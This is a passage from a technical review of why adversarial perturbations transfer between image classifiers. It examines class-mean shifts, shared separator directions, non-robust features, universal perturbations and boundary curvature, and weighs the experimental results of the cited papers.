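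φ(x + r) − φ(x) = aD + sD⊥,

where D⊥ is perpendicular to D and has the same length. They call the feature map pseudo-linear in r if the part along D is large and the sideways part is small. Their theorem says that the shift fools the model on at least some inputs if

mean of (−ya) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) · mean of |s|.

Here Δ is the cosine of the angle between w and D, and it must be well above the model's error rate. The factor in front of |s| should be √(1 − Δ²)/Δ, because a unit vector with a component of Δ along D can have a component of up to √(1 − Δ²) along D⊥. At Δ = 0.55 this correction raises the factor from 0.82 to 1.52, which makes the condition harder to meet than the published one.

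The experiment used MNIST images of 3s and 7s and a shift of length 4. The last column shows whether each model met the published condition.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Δ | Pseudo-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

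The shift left three of the four models no better than chance, which is about 50%. A person could still easily recognize the correct digit, although some images showed a faint trace of the other one. The convolutional network lost the least accuracy even though its last layer had the highest Δ. Its feature map did not preserve the direction of the shift.

The effect also appeared with all ten digits, where a version of the shift that changed each pixel by up to 0.3 reduced accuracy to between 2% for a linear model and 66% for a convolutional network. On the DREBIN apps, changing an average of fewer than 10 of the 1,000 features reduced accuracy from more than 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

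The data alone therefore contain a direction that harms several kinds of model, but the class-mean shift is long. On the ten-digit task, moving along the gradient reached a neural network's decision boundary after an average distance of only 1.64. Class means can't explain why separately trained models share directions that reach the boundary over such a short distance.

### A direction that fools every linear separator

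Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that some shared directions must exist. They call a direction adversarial if some step along it, however long, changes a correct label.

Take a training set that some linear classifier labels perfectly. Many linear classifiers will usually do so. The maximum-margin classifier is the one whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training input, and an SVM computes it. Its weight vector w* is a combination of the training inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ:

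w* = Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ,  where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢyᵢ = 0.

Now take any other linear classifier (w, b) that labels the whole training set correctly, which means that yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0 for every i. Then

w·w* = Σ λᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) = Σ λᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0.

The middle step adds b · Σ λᵢyᵢ, which is zero. The last sum is positive because none of its terms is negative and at least one λᵢ is above zero. Moving an input x with label y along −yw* therefore lowers every linear separator's score for the correct label at a constant rate, so the input eventually crosses every separator's boundary.

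Other directions share this property with the maximum-margin direction. Every separator gives a higher score to a positive training input x₊ than to a negative one x₋, so w·(x₊ − x₋) > 0. Averaging over all such pairs gives w·δ > 0, where δ is the difference between the class means. A long enough step along δ, or along the line between any two training inputs of different classes, will therefore also fool every linear separator.

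A two-dimensional example shows how long that can be. The positive inputs are (0, 1) and (10, 1), and the negative inputs are (0, −1) and (−10, −1). The maximum-margin boundary is the horizontal axis, with w* = (0, 1) and a margin of 1. A classifier with weights (1, s) and b = 0 also separates the data for any s > 0. For each of four separators, the table gives two distances from (10, 1) to the boundary.

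| Weights | Shortest distance to the boundary | Distance straight down, along −w* |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 7.8 | 11 |
| (1, 0.1) | 10.0 | 101 |
| (1, 0.01) | 10.0 | 1,001 |

Moving straight down changes the label under all four classifiers, but the distance needed grows without limit as s approaches zero. This contradicts a remark by Charles and colleagues that, for each training set, a single perturbation length works for every separator and every training input. Their theorem guarantees a shared direction but not a small perturbation.

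Their result about length is weaker. With w* scaled to length 1, an input is sure to cross the boundary after any distance greater than the maximum margin times the ratio of the input's score to the lowest training score. Only the lowest-scoring input is sure to cross after a distance equal to the maximum margin. That margin is half the gap between the two classes, which may be large.

### Independent samples and simple networks

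Two models rarely have the same training set, and few label all of it correctly. Charles and colleagues therefore consider two linear classifiers trained on independent samples of n inputs from the same distribution. Each classifier is correct, with a score of at least 1, on all but a fraction η of its own sample. With probability at least 1 − 4/n², a single direction is adversarial for both classifiers on at least

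(1 − 2η)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

inputs from each sample, where B limits the length of the weight vectors and R the length of the inputs. With n = 10,000 and η = 5%, this comes to 7,786 − 200BR, so the guarantee is empty unless BR is below about 39.

The proof applies the first theorem to the inputs that both classifiers label correctly. If length didn't matter, an attacker could easily find a direction that changes the target's label, since the line between two inputs of different classes is enough if the target labels both correctly. Finding a short one is difficult, and the theorem doesn't address that.

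The extension to neural networks covers two-layer ReLU networks, in which each hidden neuron outputs zero if its input is negative, provided the output weights are all zero or positive. The inputs that such a network labels −1 form a convex region, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside. If one training input lies inside this region and another lies outside, a flat surface separates the outside input from the region, and the direction from the first input to the second crosses that surface. Any other input in the region will also cross it after moving far enough in the same direction. For every such network that labels these two inputs this way, that one direction therefore changes the label of every input labelled −1. The argument doesn't guarantee this for the other class, and networks in ordinary use have output weights of both signs.

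Charles and colleagues also show that the maximum-margin direction need not fool these networks. Suppose the positive inputs are at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and the negative one is at (0, −1), so that the maximum-margin direction w* points straight up. The network printed in their proof mislabels two of these points, but a simpler network proves the claim. It labels an input −1 inside the vertical strip where the first coordinate is between −½ and ½, and +1 outside it. This network classifies all three points correctly, but moving the negative point straight up never changes its label, because the point stays in the strip. The class-mean direction also points straight up, so it fails too. Moving the negative point toward (1, 1) does take it out of the strip and change its label.

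Their experiments showed a similar asymmetry on MNIST. They trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear SVMs, each on 10,000 random images, and attacked them with PGD perturbations of up to 0.4 per pixel. Perturbations transferred among the SVMs and among the networks. Those computed on networks were also much more effective than random noise against the SVMs, but those computed on SVMs were only slightly more effective than noise against the networks. The attacks followed each model's own gradient, so the experiments confirm that transfer occurs but don't test the directions in the theorems.

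### Predictive features that a small change can reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered a reason why the data might fix short directions too. They define a feature as any function that assigns a number to an input, and call it useful if that number is correlated with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget, and non-robust if it does not. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a model will use non-robust features as readily as robust ones. Separately trained models are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses these shared features will fool them all.

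In one of their theoretical models, each class is a Gaussian cloud, centred at μ for one class and −μ for the other, with the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier has the weight vector Σ⁻¹μ. Suppose μ = (1, 0.2) and the two coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The weights are then (1, 20). The second coordinate gets most of the weight because it varies so little within each class, even though the class means are close together along it. The boundary is 0.25 away from μ along the weight vector, compared with 1.02 along the line between the class means. Any model that learns this distribution well will have similar weights, so a perturbation slightly longer than 0.25 along the weight vector will transfer.

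To show that real image data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images with wrong labels:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They chose a wrong target class for each training image and perturbed the image slightly until the classifier gave that class.
3. They relabelled the image with the target class. To a person, it looked like an unchanged picture with the wrong label.
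4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

In one version, they picked the target class at random, so it occasionally matched the true one. In the other, the original class determined the target, so all dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. The table gives accuracy on normal test images from CIFAR-10 and from a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

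| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets set by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. A network that had learned from the visible content would have associated dogs with the wrong label and misclassified normal images of dogs. The trained network instead reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so the perturbations must have contained information about real images of the target class. The random version is less conclusive because the perturbations can also add faint traces of robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in that version to such traces.

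Ilyas and colleagues then connected the result to transfer. They used a ResNet-50 to make the perturbed data with class-determined targets and trained five other architectures on them. The architectures that learned more from these data were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after normal training, as shared non-robust features would predict. But five architectures are a small sample, and the correlation doesn't show why some share more features with a ResNet-50 than others. The cause could be the data or a similarity in design.

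Another of their experiments changed only the data. They built training images in which only the features used by an adversarially trained model helped predict the label. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy on both normal and attacked images. The data therefore affect how vulnerable a model becomes, even with the same training method. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they added that they did not consider the dataset the only cause, since some architectures may be unable to learn certain non-robust features.

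The division between robust and non-robust features may also be less sharp than the definitions imply. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same patterns as more robust ones, and uses this to build targeted perturbations that transfer well. If so, the shared directions may have more to do with what people see in an image than the look of the perturbations suggests.

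### Fragile models that do not fool each other

Tramèr and colleagues altered images of 3s and 7s to show that adversarial perturbations need not transfer between two accurate but fragile models trained on the same data, which disproves the strongest version of the data view. On the original images, perturbations of length 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic model at a rate above 60%. They then changed two central pixels so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. This is an exclusive-or (XOR) pattern, in which neither pixel alone reveals the class.

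A linear model can't use the pattern, because it only adds up a separate contribution from each pixel. A quadratic model can multiply the pixels, and the sign of the product identifies the digit perfectly. Both models remained easy to fool, but with different perturbations. The usual gradient attack fooled only the linear model, and reversing the sign of the product fooled only the quadratic model.

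If both signs are equally common at each pixel, the two pixels in the XOR pattern also have a mean of zero for both digits, so the class-mean shift doesn't change them. The example is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset has a similar property. But it shows that one dataset can contain several sets of predictive features, and that the type of model affects which set it learns. On this account, transfer requires models to have training data in common and to tend to learn the same features from it.

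Even networks of identical design, trained on the same images, have adversarial directions that they don't share. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, modified PGD to find them. He attacked one ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR-10, using ten others that differed only in their random starting weights. Each step pushed the attacked network toward a wrong target class and the other ten toward the correct class. He then tested the perturbed images on a newly trained network that was not used in the attack. The last column gives the test accuracy of a network trained on the perturbed and relabelled images, as in the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues.

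| Attack | Success on source | Success on new network | Accuracy after relabelled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Modified PGD, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Modified PGD, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Adversarial directions specific to one network are evidently easy to find within the same perturbation budget. Nakkiran concluded that some adversarial examples exploit real features of the data and others exploit accidents of a particular model. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and pointed out that it supports their account of transfer, because the perturbations that failed to transfer were also useless for training.

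Because the modified attack pushes ten networks toward the correct class, it may add features of that class as well as remove the shared part of a perturbation. Those features would help any new network classify the input correctly, so the near-zero transfer rates would overstate how much of an ordinary perturbation is specific to one model. In either case, perturbations designed not to fool ten networks also rarely fooled an eleventh, so the networks must have had a good deal in common.

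Nakkiran also built a task in which the data contain no fragile direction. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. When a ResNet18 had been trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data. Nakkiran did not test whether these perturbations transfer.

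### Directions that the data leave free

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, identified one source of directions that the data do not fix. They assume that all inputs lie in a flat subspace with ℓ fewer dimensions than the input space. Real images come fairly close to this. On MNIST, 153 of the 784 dimensions account for 95% of the variance. Their network has m hidden neurons,

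N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x),

and training adjusts only the weight vectors wᵢ.

Each training step changes wᵢ by adding multiples of training inputs. These inputs all lie in the data subspace, so the part of wᵢ outside the subspace keeps its random starting value however long the training lasts. These leftover weights have no effect on normal inputs, which have no component outside the subspace. They do respond when an attacker moves an input out of it. With standard starting weights, the part of the gradient outside the subspace very probably has a length of at least

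√(pℓ/(2d)),

where p is the share of neurons active at that input. If d = 784, the data fill 32 dimensions and half the neurons are active, this lower limit is about 0.49.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a small perturbation will change the label, because neurons can switch on or off along the way. A second theorem therefore constructs a single direction outside the subspace that changes the label of any input in the subspace. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), which allows at most three hidden neurons for the same 784 input dimensions and 32 data dimensions. The experiments went further, to three-layer networks trained on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. In these networks, smaller initial weights in the first layer increased the distance to the boundary in directions outside the subspace and had almost no effect on distances within it.

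Melamed and colleagues trace the large gradients to random initialisation. Their theorems concern one network at a time, but we can infer from them that these gradients should differ between models. Two networks with independent starting weights would have unrelated leftover weights, so the cosine between their directions outside the subspace would typically be about 1/√752, or 0.036. If the boundaries were flat and equally distant, a perturbation along one network's direction would have to be about 27 times as long to fool the other network as to fool the first. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights could be an exception, since they would inherit the same leftover weights. A direct test would confine perturbations to the unused dimensions and compare how well they transfer between networks that started from the same weights and between networks that did not.

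This may explain some of the results from the modified attack. Nakkiran suggested that a gradient has a component along the data, which contains features, and a random component pointing away from the data. Standard PGD follows both. If the inference is right, only the first component should transfer between independently initialised networks. Its share of the gradient would depend on the training method as well as the data. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, gradually removes the leftover weights. Real images also have some variance in every direction that matters to the network, so training will alter the leftover weights at least a little.

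### Looking for shared directions across a dataset

More recent work has tried to learn the shared directions from data. Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space*, represent each perturbation as a combination of directions learned from a whole dataset. The same directions are mixed differently for each image. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the resulting attacks transferred well to other models. Liu and Canu (2025), in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, used a greedy algorithm to learn a similar set of directions on the same datasets. They report that a space learned on one network also works on others, and that the space learned on an ordinary network is contained in the one learned on a robust network. They conclude that the data distribution is the underlying cause of adversarial examples.

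The results are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. Networks trained on the same dataset usually also have similar architectures and training methods, so their agreement could come from the data, from these similarities, or from both. More informative tests would vary the data while keeping the architecture fixed, or repeat the comparison with models as different as the linear and quadratic ones in the XOR experiment.

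Learning a set of directions that attackers can mix is also different from finding one direction that works on every image. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) tests how well universal perturbations and ordinary ones, made for individual images, transfer from a ResNet-18 to a second ResNet-18 and to a VGG16, an older convolutional design. With an ℓ2 budget of 6, the universal perturbations transferred much less well to both. If the data mainly fixed one direction for the whole dataset, as the class-mean shift might suggest, universal perturbations should have transferred at least as well as the others. The paper concludes that models share fewer of the features that universal perturbations exploit. Leftover starting weights may also contribute to the weak transfer, since the direction Melamed and colleagues constructed is universal within one network but probably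 useless against another.

The shared directions also seem to exist only in the input space. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* compares perturbations of an image's pixels with perturbations of the activations inside a network, using ResNet18 classifiers with about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The pixel perturbations transferred, but the activation perturbations showed little or no transfer, even when the attacker optimised them on several networks at once. Perturbations of the first layer's activations did occasionally transfer. These results are consistent with the data view, because every network receives the same pixels and labels but can arrange its internal features differently.

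## The view that boundaries repeat the same few orientations across inputs

A single universal perturbation can fool a model on most images. This is surprising because there is no obvious reason why a step that crosses the decision boundary near a photograph of a dog should also cross it near a photograph of a car. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) proposed that the boundary faces one of a few directions around most images, so a perturbation that works on one image often works on others.

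This view describes how one model's decision boundaries are oriented across inputs. It explains transfer only if separately trained models share those orientations, which requires separate evidence.

### One perturbation for many images

The search for a universal perturbation v starts from zero and goes through a set of images. For each image x, if the model still gives x + v the same label as x, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the shortest extra step that takes x + v to the boundary, and adds it to v. Whenever v exceeds the budget, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest vector inside the budget. It repeats this process until v changes the labels of a chosen share of the images, called the fooling rate. Unlike the transfer rate, the fooling rate includes images that the model misclassified from the start.

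Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet training images to find perturbations that fooled six networks on 78 to 94% of 50,000 new images, while changing each pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. For one of the networks, GoogLeNet, even a search on 500 images, too few to cover all thousand classes, produced a fooling rate above 30%. Shuffling the images gave five different perturbations for GoogLeNet, and no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1.

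Universal perturbations are short compared with an image but much longer than the distance to the nearest boundary. In a second set of experiments, their ℓ2 length was limited to 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that a random perturbation would need a length of about 20,000 to change the label of most images. Dividing by √d, which is about 388, puts the nearest boundary point at a distance of about 52, so the universal perturbation is nearly 40 times as long as the shortest one for a typical image. If the boundary is flat, a vector of length 2,000 needs a cosine of only 52/2,000, or 0.026, with the shortest path to reach it. That is ten times the typical cosine of a random vector, so the boundary's orientations near different images must be correlated, though perhaps only weakly.

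### The matrix of boundary normals

To measure the correlation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest perturbation r(x) for each of n validation images. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where it arrives, since otherwise a nearby boundary point would be closer. Scaled to length 1, it is the boundary's unit normal there. They placed the normals side by side as the columns of a matrix:

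N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖ ].

The singular values of N show how the normals are spread across perpendicular directions. The square of the first singular value is the largest sum of the n normals' squared components along any one direction. The square of the second is the largest such sum along any direction perpendicular to that direction, and so on. The squares add up to n.

Suppose four images in three dimensions have these normals:

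(0.96, 0.28, 0), (0.96, −0.28, 0), (0.96, 0, 0.28), (0.96, 0, −0.28).

The singular values are 1.92, 0.40 and 0.40, and the first direction accounts for 92% of the sum of their squares. If every image lies at distance 1 from a flat boundary, a step of length 1.04 along this direction crosses all four boundaries. In contrast, the normals (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), each divided by √3, have three equal singular values of 1.15. These normals add up to zero, so a step toward some of the boundaries leads away from others, and no step crosses all four.

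Fast decay in the singular values therefore means that most normals lie near a subspace with few dimensions, but they can still point in different directions within it. Reversing two of the normals in the first example leaves the singular values unchanged, but a step along the first axis then crosses only two boundaries. Even when N has rank 1, as in a two-class linear classifier, a single vector can move only one of the classes toward the boundary.

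On CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, the singular values of N fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images not used to compute N. The vector fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of these images. Random vectors of the same length from the whole space fooled it on 10%, and the optimised universal perturbation fooled it on 85%.

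A rough calculation suggests that flat boundaries could produce the 38%. If every normal lay inside the 100-dimensional subspace, a random vector from it would typically have a cosine of about 0.1 with each normal. The cosine would reach the required 0.026 with the correct sign about 40% of the time. With flat boundaries, random vectors can't fool a model on more than half of its images on average, because a draw is as likely to give −v as v and only one of the two can cross a given boundary. The optimised perturbation can fool the model on more than half if most normals point partly in the same direction.

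A follow-up, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned the flat picture into a theorem. Scale the distances so that every image is 1 from its nearest boundary point, and suppose that every normal has a component of at least 1 − ξ inside an m-dimensional subspace. Then there is a vector v, no longer than

√(em) / (δ(1 − ξ)),

where e is about 2.718, such that adding or subtracting v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images. The necessary length grows with √m instead of √d. For m = 100, ξ = 0 and δ = 20%, the limit is 82 boundary distances. For a linear classifier with L classes, m is at most L − 1, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that m is typically larger than L for deep networks. With m = 1,000 the limit is 261, which is not far below the 388 for random noise and well above the 40 or so that the 2016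 perturbations needed. The bound is only an upper limit, so this gap doesn't rule out flat boundaries, but it led the researchers to look at curvature.

### Positive curvature along common directions

The plane that contains an image's shortest perturbation r and some other direction v cuts the decision boundary in a curve, which shows how the boundary bends along v. The boundary is positively curved if this curve bends around the image. A step in either direction along v then soon leaves the region with the original label, whereas a step parallel to a flat boundary never reaches it.

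Keep the boundary distance at 1, and let u be the displacement from the nearest boundary point. The theorem uses a curvature parameter κ, and in each plane to which its condition applies, the label has changed once

κ‖u‖² + r·u ≥ 0.

The paper's definition of the boundary model reverses this inequality, but the proof uses it as written here. The condition confines the original label to a disc of diameter 1/κ that touches the boundary at its nearest point. (The paper gives 1/κ as the radius.) If κ = 0.01, the disc is 100 wide and the image lies 1 from its edge. A step at right angles to the shortest route to the boundary leaves the disc after a distance of √99, or about 10.

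The theorem assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which, for almost every image, a random direction satisfies this curvature condition with probability at least 1 − β. The condition must hold out to the distance

ρ = √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ.

Therefore, some single vector no longer than ρ changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ − β of the images. With κ = 0.01, m = 100 and δ = 10%, ρ is about 34 times the boundary distance.

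The proof draws v at random from the subspace. For any image, v is likely to be nearly perpendicular to r, because a random vector in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. The curvature term then outweighs the rest and the label changes. This happens with probability at least 1 − δ − β for almost every image, so a random v fools the model on that share of images on average. At least one v must do as well as the average. The normals don't have to lie in the subspace. The argument also shows that universal perturbations can be made by finding the curved subspace and drawing vectors from it.

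Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the method on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 images. They averaged the boundary's second derivatives at the boundary points nearest to 100 training images and kept the m directions with the largest average curvature. On 1,000 validation images, the average curvature in the subspace spanned by these directions was clearly positive when m was small. Random vectors from this subspace fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of validation images. They were a fifth as long as random noise would have to be to fool it on most of those images. The 2016 algorithm had a similar fooling rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse.

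The curvature measurement is weaker than the theorem's assumption. It averages only over directions parallel to the boundary, whereas the theorem needs a minimum curvature in every direction of the plane, for almost every image and out to a distance ρ. The fooling rate is better evidence, because 85% is far above the 50% maximum for random vectors when boundaries are flat. Flat boundaries could explain this rate only if v and −v often crossed different boundaries into different wrong classes.

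A subspace of curved directions would also explain why universal perturbations are so varied and so hard to train away, since a network that learns to resist some of them could still be fooled along other directions in the subspace. In the 2016 experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the VGG-F network on images with one of ten universal perturbations added. A newly computed perturbation still fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning, and the rate was 80.0% after a second round.

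### Directions used for accuracy and for attack

The 2017 paper recommends suppressing the shared curved directions to make a classifier robust. This could reduce accuracy if the classifier needs those directions. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With friends like these, who needs adversaries?*, found that the directions a network uses to classify images overlap with those that make it vulnerable to attack. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, take the result to suggest that any gain in robustness must reduce accuracy.

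The directions a model uses to classify inputs plausibly overlap with those that fool it, since in a linear classifier the weight vector w determines both the label and the best attack. Robustness need not reduce accuracy, however, because a model can keep a direction and respond to it less steeply. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, a defence raised a network's accuracy on attacked MNIST images from 71.47% to 88.47%, and its accuracy on clean images went from 99.48% to 99.53%. MNIST is an easy dataset, which may hide a loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best defence tested by Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* raised accuracy under attack from 0.20% to 57.71%, with a much smaller drop in clean accuracy, from 93.12% to 91.41%.

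The overlap may also explain why models share orientations. If certain directions distinguish the classes well, any accurate model is likely to use them. The survey describes a related finding about features, that a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" contains patterns that look like a sea lion to a person. Similarly, the 2016 perturbations made GoogLeNet assign most images to a few dominant labels, even though the algorithm did not target any particular label.

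### From shared across inputs to shared across models

The singular values of N can't show that models share orientations, because every normal in N comes from the same network. Suppose one network's normals all lie close to the first axis and another's all lie close to the second. Both matrices have rapidly falling singular values, and each network has a universal perturbation, but neither perturbation fools the other network. The universal direction that Melamed and colleagues constructed outside the data subspace probably also fails to transfer. Low dimension makes accidental agreement between networks less likely. For two unrelated 100-dimensional subspaces of the ImageNet input space, the best-aligned pair of directions, one from each, would have a cosine of only about 0.05.

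Direct tests on other models are therefore necessary. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on each of six ImageNet networks, changing each pixel by at most 10, and applied it to all six. Each row of the table is the network used to compute the perturbation, and each column is the network it was tested on.

| Source | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
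|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| VGG-19 | 58.0% | 77.8% | 73.5% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 63.4% | 73.1% | 78.3% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 45.5% | 39.8% | 39.2% | 78.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| CaffeNet | 48.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 47.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

The average fooling rate is 84% on the source network and 52% on the others. Rates are highest between networks of similar design, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. Part of the 52% may be due more to the perturbation's size than to its direction. The 10% baseline for random vectors applies to an ℓ2 length of 2,000. Changing every pixel by 10 gives a length of about 3,880, and the paper has no random baseline for that per-pixel limit.

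The curved subspaces offer more specific evidence, because different networks share some of their curved directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a subspace for each of two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN, and compared the two by their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later angle repeats the comparison among the directions perpendicular to those already matched. The first few angles were very small, unlike those between random subspaces, but the later ones were larger. The boundary of VGG-16 was also positively curved, around most of the images shown, along a direction taken from CaffeNet's subspace. The researchers say that the sharing holds only "to some extent".

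A direction can work on nearly all of one model's inputs and still be fairly specific to that model's family. The survey collects results for universal perturbations computed on VGG-19 and gives a rule of thumb that those with higher fooling rates on the source model also do better on other models. DF-UAP, a later method, is an exception. Without access to the original training images, it fooled VGG-19 on 92.5% of images and the closely related VGG-16 on 83.4%, but ResNet-152 on only 35.4%. The 2016 perturbation fooled VGG-19 less often, at 77.8%, but ResNet-152 more often, at 58.0%.

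### Low-rank subspaces in work from 2026

Several 2026 papers describe adversarial perturbations as low-rank, but they use the term for different things. The low-rank Householder expansion uses the pattern of active neurons to find a subspace for one input in one network. In the earlier comparison, removing this subspace weakened attacks far more than removing a random subspace of the same size. The subspace has only seven dimensions, compared with 784 for MNIST inputs, so a few directions matter a great deal at each input.

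These directions need not recur, however, because the method computes a new subspace for every input, and seven dimensions per input can add up to hundreds over a dataset. The comparison also doesn't fully separate the effect of direction from that of length. A random seven-dimensional subspace contains on average less than 1% of a perturbation's squared length, so removing it barely shortens the perturbation, while removing the Householder part may shorten it considerably. A fairer control would shorten the perturbation by the same amount without changing its direction. The seven basis vectors are also weak attacks on their own, succeeding on 7.79% of images with steps of up to three times the budget, compared with 1.88% for random vectors.

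Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, did pool gradients over many images and use the result against other models. They prove that, where a network with C classes is linear, its shortest perturbation lies in a space of at most C dimensions. This result, too, concerns a single input. Their rank measurements treat each colour channel of one image as a matrix, so a low rank means that the perturbation is a simple pattern of rows and columns, not that different images share adversarial directions.

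Their attack is more relevant. They computed gradients for 9,000 images on a reference model, DenseNet-121, and trained an autoencoder on those gradients. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. The attacker estimates where the target's boundary lies by querying the target with many small random changes, drawn from the autoencoder instead of from the whole input space. The table gives the median ℓ2 length of the perturbations that one such attack, HopSkipJump, needed.

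| Target | Ordinary attack | With learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 2.05 | 1.40 |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 2.64 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-34, car models | 2.94 | 2.51 |

Gradients from one model evidently contain information that helps attack models with different designs. The benefit persisted when Liu and colleagues trained the bird classifier from scratch and took the reference gradients from photographs of faces. In that test, the median perturbation length was about 0.76, compared with 1.81 for the ordinary attack.

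The autoencoder may have learned what image gradients generally look like, for example that neighbouring pixels tend to change together, rather than a set of boundary orientations. That would explain why faces were useful against a bird classifier. The orientation account predicts that a linear subspace should help, but when Liu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, which finds the best linear subspace for the same gradients, the attack did only about as well as the ordinary one. Random noise as smooth as the gradients would be a good control. The attack also queries the target throughout, so the results are better evidence of a faster search than of a ready-made shared direction.

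Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested transfer without any queries to the target. Their adversary is a neural network that learns one rule for perturbing all images. The perturbation itself still varies from image to image, so it isn't universal in the earlier sense. They based the network's design on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a whole distribution with the least total movement, measured here by the squared distance that the images move. They trained the adversary against one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested the same perturbed images on eight other models.

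| Targets | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, perturbed images | Source's errors that the target also makes | Shared errors with different wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ResNet-18s | 90–98% | 42–52% | 82–91% | 37–48% |
| Four vision transformers | 78–92% | 49–57% | 73–81% | 54–57% |

The shares in the fourth column overstate true transfer rates because they include images that the models misclassified before any perturbation. The source misclassified 2,336 of the 9,085 perturbed images, but its clean accuracy of 92.38% means that it had already misclassified about 690 of the originals. The first of the other ResNets misclassified 58% of all perturbed images, but 91% of those that the source misclassified. For the fourth transformer, the figures were 43% and 79%. The models therefore fail on the same images more often than they would if their errors were independent, although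 images that are hard for every model could account for some of the excess. The ResNets also agreed with the source on the wrong label more often than the transformers did, which fits the stronger transfer between similar designs in the 2016 table.

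## The view that models pack features in similar ways

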